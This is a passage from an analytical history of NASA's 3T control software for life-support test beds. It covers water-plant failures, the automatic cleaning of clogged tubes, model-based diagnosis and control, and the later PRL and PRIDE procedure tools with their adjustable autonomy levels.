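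Hardware failures and power losses together stopped the water plant about 30 times. That is one stop every nine days if both counts cover only the nine months of test points, or one every two weeks if they cover the whole period of unattended running to April 2002.

Schreckenghost and colleagues call such anomalies infrequent, which they were compared with the constant adjustments of earlier tests. A crew might judge them differently. At the same rates, the water plant would stop between 40 and 66 times during a 600-day stay on Mars. A flight system should stop less often than experimental equipment, but the rate would have to be much lower before a crew could ignore the stoppages.

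### Failed pumps and ageing instruments

Bonasso and colleagues attribute the 25 halts to hardware failure but describe only one example, the failure of the reverse osmosis unit's main feed pump, without which the test could not continue. Some of the other halts may have involved control computers, which also failed often. The count therefore does not show how reliable the water equipment itself was.

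The feed pump deteriorated slowly before it failed. So did several pressure sensors and flow meters, a dew point sensor, and the blower in the evaporation unit. Most of these did not stop the test but caused intermittent faults over months, which made the cause hard to find.

An intermittent fault in the plant can look like a software error. Neither the water engineers nor the software team had enough experience with the plant to tell the two apart, and they had few tools for catching a brief event. Each time, the software team added code to record what the program was doing and spent a long time studying the results. After about six months, the staff knew how each unit behaved and could identify the cause more easily, but the main programme of the test lasted only nine months.

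A related problem was activation drift, the gradual slowing of devices as they aged. The oxygen concentrator in the post-processing unit, for example, normally took a minute and a half to reach full speed. If it took a few seconds longer, its procedure could time out even though the device still worked.

Engineers can respond by allowing the device more time to start, but they would then discover a real failure later. A longer limit also removes the warning that the device is wearing out. Recording every start-up time and looking for a rising trend would have been more informative. If a pump needed 20 seconds in January, 23 in April and 27 in July, engineers would notice the trend before the pump exceeded a 30-second limit.

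Bonasso and colleagues recommend research on machine learning to track drifting instruments and changing start-up times. They argue that a crew could not keep track of these across a whole life-support system, especially if it seldom looked at the equipment. A simple trend line might deal with the start-up times. Drifting sensors are harder to handle because their readings are no longer reliable.

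### Lost wheat

Schreckenghost and colleagues report that nutrient leaching killed some of the wheat in 1997, and that people responded by planting extra crops and adjusting the nutrient balance by hand. Barta instead attributes the problem to the first crops taking up too much of the nutrients. "Leaching" normally means that water washes nutrients away, but Schreckenghost and colleagues may have used the word loosely to describe the same shortage.

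*Performance of Wheat for Air Revitalization and Food Production* reports that staggered planting required more intensive management of the nutrient solution than growing a single batch. When all the plants are the same age, a grower can change the solution as the crop develops. In 1997, seedlings and nearly mature plants were growing at the same time. If they shared a solution, no single mixture could suit every age, and one group could use up nutrients that another would soon need. The crops still produced over 34 kg of grain, about 93 grams a day for each of the four crew members if spread over the 91 days.

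3T could not have prevented the loss, since it did not manage nutrients. At best, the gas readings would have shown the shortage only after it had damaged the plants enough that they took up less carbon dioxide and released less oxygen.

Schreckenghost and colleagues concluded from the wheat losses and the clogged water tubes that biological systems are more sensitive to their surroundings than machines are, and more likely to need intervention because they behave unexpectedly. These two examples support the conclusion only weakly, because nobody published a comparison of how often each kind of system caused trouble. The 25 hardware halts suggest that machines and computers stopped the water plant more often than biological problems did. The main difference seems to be that the biological problems lasted longer.

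### The tubes that kept clogging

The nitrifier's eight coiled tubes contained 2,400 feet (732 metres) of narrow channel lined with living film. The film had to grow for the plant to work, but not too thick, because as it thickened it narrowed the passage for air and water and raised the pressure.

A small amount of growth can make a large difference. When a single fluid flows slowly and smoothly through a round tube, the pressure needed to maintain the same flow is

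pressure ∝ 1 ÷ diameter⁴

A film that narrows the opening by 10 per cent therefore raises the pressure by about half, and a film that narrows it by 20 per cent raises the pressure to more than double. The formula is only a rough guide because the nitrifier carried a mixture of air and water.

A blocked tube also harmed the other seven. Its share of the water went through them, and the faster flow raised the pressure and could tear healthy film from their walls. If the total flow stayed the same, each open tube would carry 14 per cent more water with one tube blocked and 33 per cent more with two. Even the nitrifier's open tubes would then remove less ammonium.

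3T could shut off the pumps for a blocked tube but had no procedure for clearing it, so staff purged the tubes by hand with a strong flow of air.

Staff could manage this while the tubes needed it only occasionally. As the film matured, it grew back sooner, until they had to come in at night and at weekends. Several times a tube clogged because they forgot it or reached it late, and eventually they could not keep up.

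The job was tedious but easy to describe, which made it a good candidate for automation. About halfway through the test, the engineer responsible for the biological water processor asked the software team whether 3T's top tier could help. Bonasso and colleagues were pleased that a biological engineer had made the request, because it showed that the water team understood what each tier was for. They call the result their most rewarding experience of the project.

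### How the scheduler chose a tube

The software team wrote a small scheduler, which worked as follows:

1. Once an hour, it compared the pressure in each tube with the maximum allowed for that tube.
2. It sorted the tubes by this difference and by the time since each tube's last cleaning.
3. It started a new RAP, which raised the airflow for a set period, as the staff had done.

Staff could change each tube's maximum pressure on a display. During the first weeks, engineers wanted to watch the automatic cleanings, so the sequencer sent a notice of each one. The software combined the notice with equipment readings, and the information appeared on the display, in the log and in e-mails to subscribers.

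Bonasso and colleagues do not explain how the scheduler weighed pressure against waiting time. One simple method would be to sort by pressure first and use the time since the last cleaning to break ties. The following numbers are invented to show how that would work with four tubes:

| Tube | Pressure (kPa) | Maximum (kPa) | Amount over the maximum (kPa) | Hours since last cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
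| A | 42 | 40 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 43 | 38 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 46 | 48 | −2 | 12 |

B has the highest pressure, but B and C exceed their limits by the same amount. C has waited longer, so the scheduler cleans C now. If the cleaning works and the other pressures stay the same, the scheduler cleans B an hour later and then A. D has waited longest, but it is still within its limit, so it can wait.

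If air no longer clears C, its pressure stays 5 kPa over its maximum. The scheduler cleans B next, because B has waited longer. It then returns to C, which is still further over its limit than A, and keeps choosing C every hour until A's pressure rises enough for A to take priority. Giving more weight to waiting time would prevent this. Staff could also raise C's maximum to 42 kPa, which would put C only 1 kPa over and let A go first, but a badly clogged tube would then look almost normal.

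Towards the end of the last test point, 3T was cleaning one tube an hour, day and night, or 168 a week. Of those cleanings, 128 would fall outside a 40-hour working week. Each tube would have been due for cleaning about every eight hours. If the scheduler started only one cleaning at each hourly check, it could not have cleaned the tubes more often without a change to the code.

Eventually, air alone no longer lowered the pressure enough in a few tubes. People then returned from time to time to clean a filter in the nitrifier and release pressure through hand-operated valves along the tubes. The scheduler could repeat the air treatment as often as necessary, but the software could not operate the valves because they had no motors.

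Bonasso and colleagues conclude that the water team could not have kept the biological processor working through the second half of the test without automatic cleaning. That seems likely, since manual cleaning had already failed. They also cite the request for a scheduler as evidence that the test needed artificial intelligence, which is less convincing because they describe the scheduling problem as simple. Once every tube needed cleaning three times a day, a timer that cleaned them in a fixed order would have worked nearly as well. Sorting was more useful earlier, when some tubes clogged faster than others. 3T probably helped most by letting the team add the cleaning procedure to a running plant and connect it to the existing pressure readings and displays.

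### Were people needed only for exceptions?

The 1998 claim is fairly well supported for the gas transfer between burns and harvests. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that engineers checked the system three or four times a day in both tests. In 1997 that would be 21 to 28 checks a week, and routine console work took six to eight hours a week. If all of that time went to checks, each check averaged 13 to 23 minutes, which left little time for prolonged manual control in an ordinary week.

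Burns and harvests fit the claim poorly because the software's own planner scheduled them. Even if only nine burns took place while 3T was in control, they accounted for over a third of the engineers' console hours.

In 2001, Malin and Schreckenghost avoided this difficulty by defining human support "by exception" more broadly, as support during critical operations, anomalies or unusual situations. A waste burn is a critical operation, so supporting one every four days can count as support by exception. The definition accurately describes when the engineers were busy, but "by exception" no longer means that their help was rarely needed.

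Other papers by the same people are more realistic about maintenance. In 1998 Dorais, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues wrote that a crew would have to disable automatic control for routine jobs, such as calibration and recharging batteries, and for occasional repairs. In their scenario of a day at a Mars base, the crew changes the wick in the water system by hand while the software keeps running and warns them if they forget to turn off the evaporation unit first. By 2002 Schreckenghost and colleagues listed calibration and filter changes as normal manual activities, separate from repairs.

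The water test also shows how an exceptional job can become routine. The first clogged tube was probably a surprise, but by the time staff were coming in at weekends, cleaning the tubes was ordinary work that the software could not yet do. Even one cleaning per tube per day would have meant 56 a week, more than twice the number of hardware halts in the whole test. The new RAP then handled the cleaning until the tubes needed a different treatment.

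Faults in the controller also created work that a manually operated plant would not have had. People ran two water units by hand when the control computers kept resetting, restarted the sequencer after corrupted data stopped it, and investigated time limits that no longer suited the equipment.

Such repairs also needed people with different skills. A technician could change a wick or clean a filter by following instructions, but finding an intermittent fault meant adding code to a running control system and interpreting the results. In Houston, the programmers who had written that system were on call.

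## Later choices: diagnostic models and procedures shared by people and software

The developers of 3T tried two ways to rely less on programmers who knew every RAP. They added a model of the equipment so the software could identify which part had failed. They also wrote operating procedures that a technician could read and a computer could carry out.

### Inferring a fault from a model

In January 2001, as the full water test was starting, Malin and Schreckenghost presented the Adjustable Autonomy Testbed. It connected 3T to Livingstone, a diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center that had also been part of the Remote Agent. The plant it controlled was a CONFIG simulation of the three kinds of machine that had done most of the air recycling in 1997.

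A Livingstone model lists the components of a plant and the connections between them. Each component has normal and faulty modes, with conditions for moving from one mode to another. For example, the normal modes of the blower in the carbon dioxide remover were "off", "turning on", "on" and "turning off". Its faulty modes included "unexpectedly off", "on with the flow blocked" and "unknown fault".

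Livingstone compares the expected effects of each command with the readings and infers the most likely mode of each component. Malin and Schreckenghost give this example:

1. The sequencer turns on the heat exchanger.
2. According to the model, the air should now get cooler as it passes through.
3. The temperature readings show no drop.
4. Livingstone infers that the heat exchanger is unexpectedly off.

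A RAP with a timeout could have detected the same failure, but it would have recorded only that the temperature had not fallen in time. Livingstone identified the part and the kind of fault, so the sequencer could decide whether to restart the blower itself or ask a person to restart the heat exchanger. A sample log lists a command to turn the blower off before the command to turn it on, probably to clear the old command. Livingstone also notified the sequencer when the fault had cleared.

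Bad readings are harder to deal with, since a broken thermometer could also show no drop in temperature. The model included the temperature sensors as components with their own modes, so in principle Livingstone could identify the sensor as the fault. Its diagnosis would depend on how likely the model's builders thought each fault was. Separate modes are also less suited to a flow meter that drifts a little each week than to a blower that stops, and drift was a common problem in the water plant.

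The demonstration covered two kinds of failure in a simulation. It showed that the diagnosis and the recovery procedures could work together, but did not test how often Livingstone would correctly diagnose faults in a real, ageing plant.

### Choosing settings by looking ahead

In 2005, Biswas and colleagues from Vanderbilt University and the 3T team compared procedures with a different use of models. The Vanderbilt researchers used models to choose settings for working equipment as well as to find faults. The test case was a simulated base at the Moon's south pole, where four astronauts would live for 90 days, with two weeks of sunlight followed by two weeks of darkness.

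Each unit of the simulated base had its own controller. The controller used a model to predict the results of the available settings over a short period, and gave each result a score:

score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + …

Each *P* is a measure of performance, such as water produced or power used. Each *w* is a weight between −1 and 1 that reflects how much the measure matters, with negative weights for measures to keep low. The controller chose the setting that led to the best score, then looked ahead again from the new state.

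In an invented example, a water unit can make 3 litres an hour with 1 kilowatt or 5 litres an hour with 2.5 kilowatts. With weights of 0.5 for water and −0.4 for power, the slow setting scores 1.1 and the fast one 1.5, so the controller runs the unit fast. If power becomes scarce during the lunar night and its weight changes to −1, the slow setting scores 0.5 and the fast one 0. The controller then slows the unit down, although nobody has written a procedure for the lunar night.

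Controllers at the next level kept the tanks between units from running low or overflowing. A supervisory controller at the top allocated resources over the whole mission and planned the crew's daily schedule.

In the simulation, the store of drinking water fell from 650 litres to 150 over the 90 days. At that rate, about 5.6 litres a day, the remaining water would have lasted another 27 days. Biswas and colleagues assume that the crew used 9 litres of water a day. If that is the figure for each person, the loss was about 15 per cent of the crew's use. In the published graph of stored gases, which covers only 100 hours, the oxygen tank stayed between 9.8 and 10 kg and the carbon dioxide never exceeded 1.4 kg.

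Biswas and colleagues argue that such steady levels would let engineers build smaller tanks and save launch mass. However, the simulated equipment came from their own models and did not have the clogged tubes and ageing pumps that caused so much trouble in Houston. The group also did not run 3T on the simulated base, so the results do not show how much of the steadiness came from looking ahead.

### What procedures and models each lacked

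| | 3T procedures | Vanderbilt's model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Maintenance, special operations, recovery from known faults and work shared with people | Sharing scarce resources and adjusting units as conditions change |
| Weaknesses | No model of how the plant changes over time, so less efficient use of resources and less smooth changes between settings | No knowledge of special procedures and no meaningful display for users |
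| Evidence | Months of running real air and water equipment | Simulation only |

The water test illustrates both weaknesses. The engineers took more than a week and a half to find a good interval between membrane cleanings, and they might have found one sooner with an accurate model of the membranes. But a model of water flow would not have contained the steps for drying and replacing a wick, which people had to do by hand.

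Biswas and colleagues drew up 17 requirements for a system that would combine the two approaches. Eight concern control, five concern faults, three concern people, and the last is to reduce the equipment's mass. One requirement is that operators can override control at any level while the unaffected systems keep running.

In the proposed design, the 3T planner would check its plans against the model's forecasts of resource use. The sequencer would choose the procedures, and the supervisory controller would turn them into a schedule of equipment settings. Each level would still report its failures to the one above.

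Biswas and colleagues illustrate the design with an imagined problem before a spacewalk planned for day 18. The carbon dioxide remover develops a leak and a partly blocked outlet. At first its controller compensates by changing the heater temperature and pump speeds. By day ten the fault has grown, and clearing the stored gas will take five days instead of four. The sequencer cannot make up the lost day, so the planner schedules a two-day repair and moves the spacewalk to day 20.

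The commander rejects this plan because the spacewalk includes an experiment that depends on the positions of the Earth and the Moon, a constraint missing from the planner's data. The planner then keeps the original date, cancels the crew's exercise until after the spacewalk and postpones the repair. The missing fact concerned the purpose of the spacewalk, so better models of the equipment would not have helped.

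No software had carried out this scenario. Biswas and colleagues were still building the combined system in 2005 and planned to evaluate it on another simulated lunar mission.

### Procedures that a computer can also follow

*Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2006) proposed introducing automation through the tens of thousands of written procedures NASA already had for the space shuttle and the space station. Shuttle crews carried their procedures in printed books. The station's procedures were computer files, but the files specified only layout, such as fonts and indentation, and not what each step was supposed to achieve.

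Carrying out these procedures by hand was slow. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes a 19-page procedure for starting the station's air system. For each command, the operator had to find the right page of the control display, press a button, check a reading and return to the text. People on the ground sent thousands of commands a year to the station's life-support equipment.

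The team's solution was the Procedure Representation Language (PRL). A PRL file keeps the text that people read and adds the commands, readings and conditions that a computer needs. A procedure consists of steps, and each step contains instructions. An instruction may send a command, check a reading, wait, call another procedure, or direct a person to operate a device by hand.

Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, in *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures*, define five kinds of condition:

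| Condition | When the software checks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start condition | Before starting | The procedure waits until it is true |
| Precondition | After the start condition | If false, the procedure fails at once |
| Invariant condition | Throughout | If it becomes false, the procedure fails |
| End condition | Throughout | When true, the procedure is finished |
| Post-condition | After finishing | If false, the procedure has failed |

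Much of this resembles a RAP, which also has a context and a test of success. The team wrote a program that translated PRL procedures into RAPs so that 3T's sequencer could run them. Bonasso also developed a translator from RAPs to PRL, according to *Pete Bonasso*, a biography from TRACLabs, the Houston company where several of the 3T developers later worked. Kortenkamp and colleagues claimed no research advance in the programs that carried out the procedures. The main change was that operators could read the same file that the computer ran, whereas few of them could have read a RAP's Lisp-based code.

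The team began developing an editor called PRIDE (Procedure Integrated Development Environment) so that specialists could write procedures without learning to program. They could drag commands and readings from a list into a diagram of the procedure. They still had to foresee what could go wrong, as people writing RAPs did.

The shared procedures also had to include knowledge that the old ones left out. Schreckenghost and colleagues note in their 2008 paper that some steps must follow a fixed order because of the equipment, such as closing one valve before opening another. Other steps are ordered only because people find the sequence easier to learn. Operators learned the difference in training, but it has to be written into the procedure file for software to use it.

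### Who chooses the level of autonomy

The 2008 version had three levels of autonomy, which the team chose after interviewing flight controllers:

| Level | Who carries out the instruction | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person, using the equipment's own displays | Prompts the person and asks when the action is complete |
| Consent | The software, after a person approves | Asks for approval, then acts and checks the result |
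| Automated | The software | Acts when the conditions are met and checks the result |

A procedure's author marks each instruction as manual only, automated only, or mixed, meaning that the file contains both a manual and an automated method. The operator then chooses a level of automation within those limits. An instruction without a setting takes the level of its step, and a step without one takes the level of the whole procedure. An operator can therefore automate a procedure with one setting and keep a single valve under manual control with another.

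Software cannot turn a valve that has no motor or confirm an action that no sensor can detect. Responses needed within milliseconds belong in faster flight software. Flight rules may require a person's approval, and a procedure's author may decide that some choices are better left to people.

Operators could change the levels without editing the procedure, which avoided costly recertification. However, the team designed and tested these changes to be made just before a procedure started, whereas engineers in the life-support tests had taken over equipment while its procedures were running.

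If the operator refused consent, the software stopped the procedure and exited, so an operator who wanted to do only that step by hand had to choose the manual level beforehand. The software also did not decide for itself when to ask for help, whereas the sequencer had done so in 2001 when the heat exchanger failed.

Schreckenghost and colleagues tried the levels on a simulation of the space station's power system. They tripped a power switch and ran the 16-step response twice, first with every step manual and then with eight steps automated. Both runs succeeded, and the second seemed faster because the operator had to find fewer display pages. The two runs show that one file can support both ways of working, but they provide little evidence about errors or time saved. The team also tried five procedures for a remotely supervised robot, both in simulation and on the real machine.

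### Starting the distiller

The *cascade distillation system* brought these ideas back to water recovery. Its spinning, five-stage distiller evaporated waste water in a partial vacuum and condensed the clean vapour. The rotation also separated gas from liquid, which do not separate on their own in weightlessness. *Cascade Distillation Subsystem Development Testing* (Callahan, Lubman and colleagues, 2008) gives targets of up to 5 kg of water an hour, using less than about 290 watt-hours per kilogram. At the full rate, the system would treat 120 kg a day, slightly more than the 91-day test had treated for four people, and use up to 1.45 kilowatts.

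Kortenkamp and colleagues print a simplified start-up procedure. Its preconditions are that coolant is flowing, the vacuum pressure is normal and the feed tank is full. The software then works through these actions:

1. Start the distiller at 1,200 revolutions a minute.
2. Apply a vacuum to all systems.
3. Fill the cold loop with purified water.
4. Fill the hot loop with waste water.
5. Start the flow of product water.
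6. Wait for the product tank to get heavier.

Filling the cold loop is a separate procedure with a 60-second limit. It applies a vacuum to the distiller, opens the valve to the product tank, opens the purified water valve, waits for a signal that the loop is full, and then closes the water valve. An operator who sets this step to manual has to do all of that by hand, but the software still checks the preconditions.

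One precondition is that the distiller is turning at exactly 1,200 revolutions a minute. If it is still speeding up when the software reaches this point, the procedure fails at once. A start condition would make the software wait, and a range of acceptable speeds would allow for small variations.

The time limit could cause a more serious problem. If the loop does not fill within 60 seconds, the procedure as printed stops before the instruction that closes the water valve and would leave it open, much as the stopped sequencer had left pumps running in the earlier water plant. Kortenkamp and colleagues were explaining the language and had several dozen procedures for the distiller, so another one may have dealt with this. But the example shows that an easily read procedure can omit what should happen after a failure.

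### The 18-month distillation test

Bonasso and colleagues moved 3T into small controllers inside the equipment. They also replaced the old message system with CORBA, a standard that lets programs on different computers call one another's functions. The switch to CORBA probably reduced dependence on a central message server like the one that had brought down the whole water plant.

In July 2007, Bonasso and colleagues described the test as lasting 18 months. This must have been its planned length, because earlier that year Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote that Honeywell was still building the distiller and that testing would run in the spring and summer. Bonasso (2008), in *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing*, calls it a "year long" test.

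Later accounts fit the shorter length better. According to *Cascade Distillation Subsystem Development*, the first round of testing ended in NASA's 2008 fiscal year, which closed on 30 September 2008. An 18-month run would have had to start by the end of March 2007 to finish by then. *Unit Operation Performance Testing of Cascade Distillation Subsystem* dates the extensive testing to 2008 and 2009, so work on the prototype continued after the first round.

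Bonasso reports that the distiller ran autonomously and continuously under 3T, and that people could take over any part or all of it. This is stronger evidence for the redesigned controller than for the shared procedures, because the team had written the distiller's operations both in PRL and directly as RAPs.

The team also tried the shared procedures on routine control and malfunctions in a lunar habitat testbed at Johnson. *Adjustable Automation for Lunar Habitat Control* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes these trials and the testbed, which combined simulations with some real hardware. The early version connected a simulation of life support, crew and spacewalks to a simulation of power distribution.

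### From life support to mission control

PRIDE grew into a wider set of tools for writing, displaying and running procedures. NASA traces it to small-business research contracts that the Ames Research Center began awarding to TRACLabs in 2006. Another NASA account lists its use for station medical procedures in 2008, spacewalk procedures in 2011 and the experimental lander Morpheus in 2012. In 2013 TRACLabs began marketing the software to private industry, starting with oil companies. Most of these uses were for writing procedures, and they are not evidence that a computer carried out any of the procedures.

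The later work closest to the life-support test beds took place in HERA, a NASA habitat on the ground where crews live as if on a space mission. In four two-week missions, TRACLabs used PRIDE procedures to automate habitat systems and studied the effects on human performance, according to the company's *Habitat Automation*. Marking an action as manual or automated changed the level of autonomy, and the displays showed automated actions as procedures the crew could read.

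The fullest later description concerns Dream Chaser, an uncrewed spaceplane designed to carry cargo to the space station. In *Integrated Mission Operation Concepts for the Dream Chaser® Cargo System*, Gabbert, Devereaux and colleagues (2021) describe a scheduling program that starts a PRIDE procedure when it is due. PRIDE sends the commands through a separate control program, and the results return to the schedule. This division resembles 3T's planner, sequencer and skills, although the three programs came from different projects.

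Operators can work through a PRIDE procedure themselves or let a program called PAX run it. PAX pauses at any instruction that the author or operator has reserved for a person. It can run without supervision, but if nobody responds, it waits indefinitely. A long wait may be harmless in a routine cargo check but could have killed the microbes in the water plant.

PRIDE also keeps a database of every action by a person or the software, how long each procedure took, and whether it succeeded. Gabbert and colleagues use these times to predict how long a procedure should take. The same records could also reveal the kind of activation drift that caused timeouts in the water plant.

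Gabbert, Devereaux and colleagues (2023) presented another version of the paper in Dubai in March 2023. It is the latest firmly dated account of the software's use in operations. Dream Chaser had not yet flown, so the paper described a system ready for a mission but had no mission results to report. Before the flight of its IM-1 mission, which landed on the Moon in February 2024, Intuitive Machines announced that it would use PRIDE for the mission.

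Evidence of use in 2025 and 2026 is weaker. TRACLabs lists PRIDE and habitat automation among its projects, but the list is undated. A NASA project record describes PRIDE as "currently used by many NASA projects" and names the X-57, an experimental electric aircraft. NASA ended the X-57 project in 2023, so this description is at least three years old.
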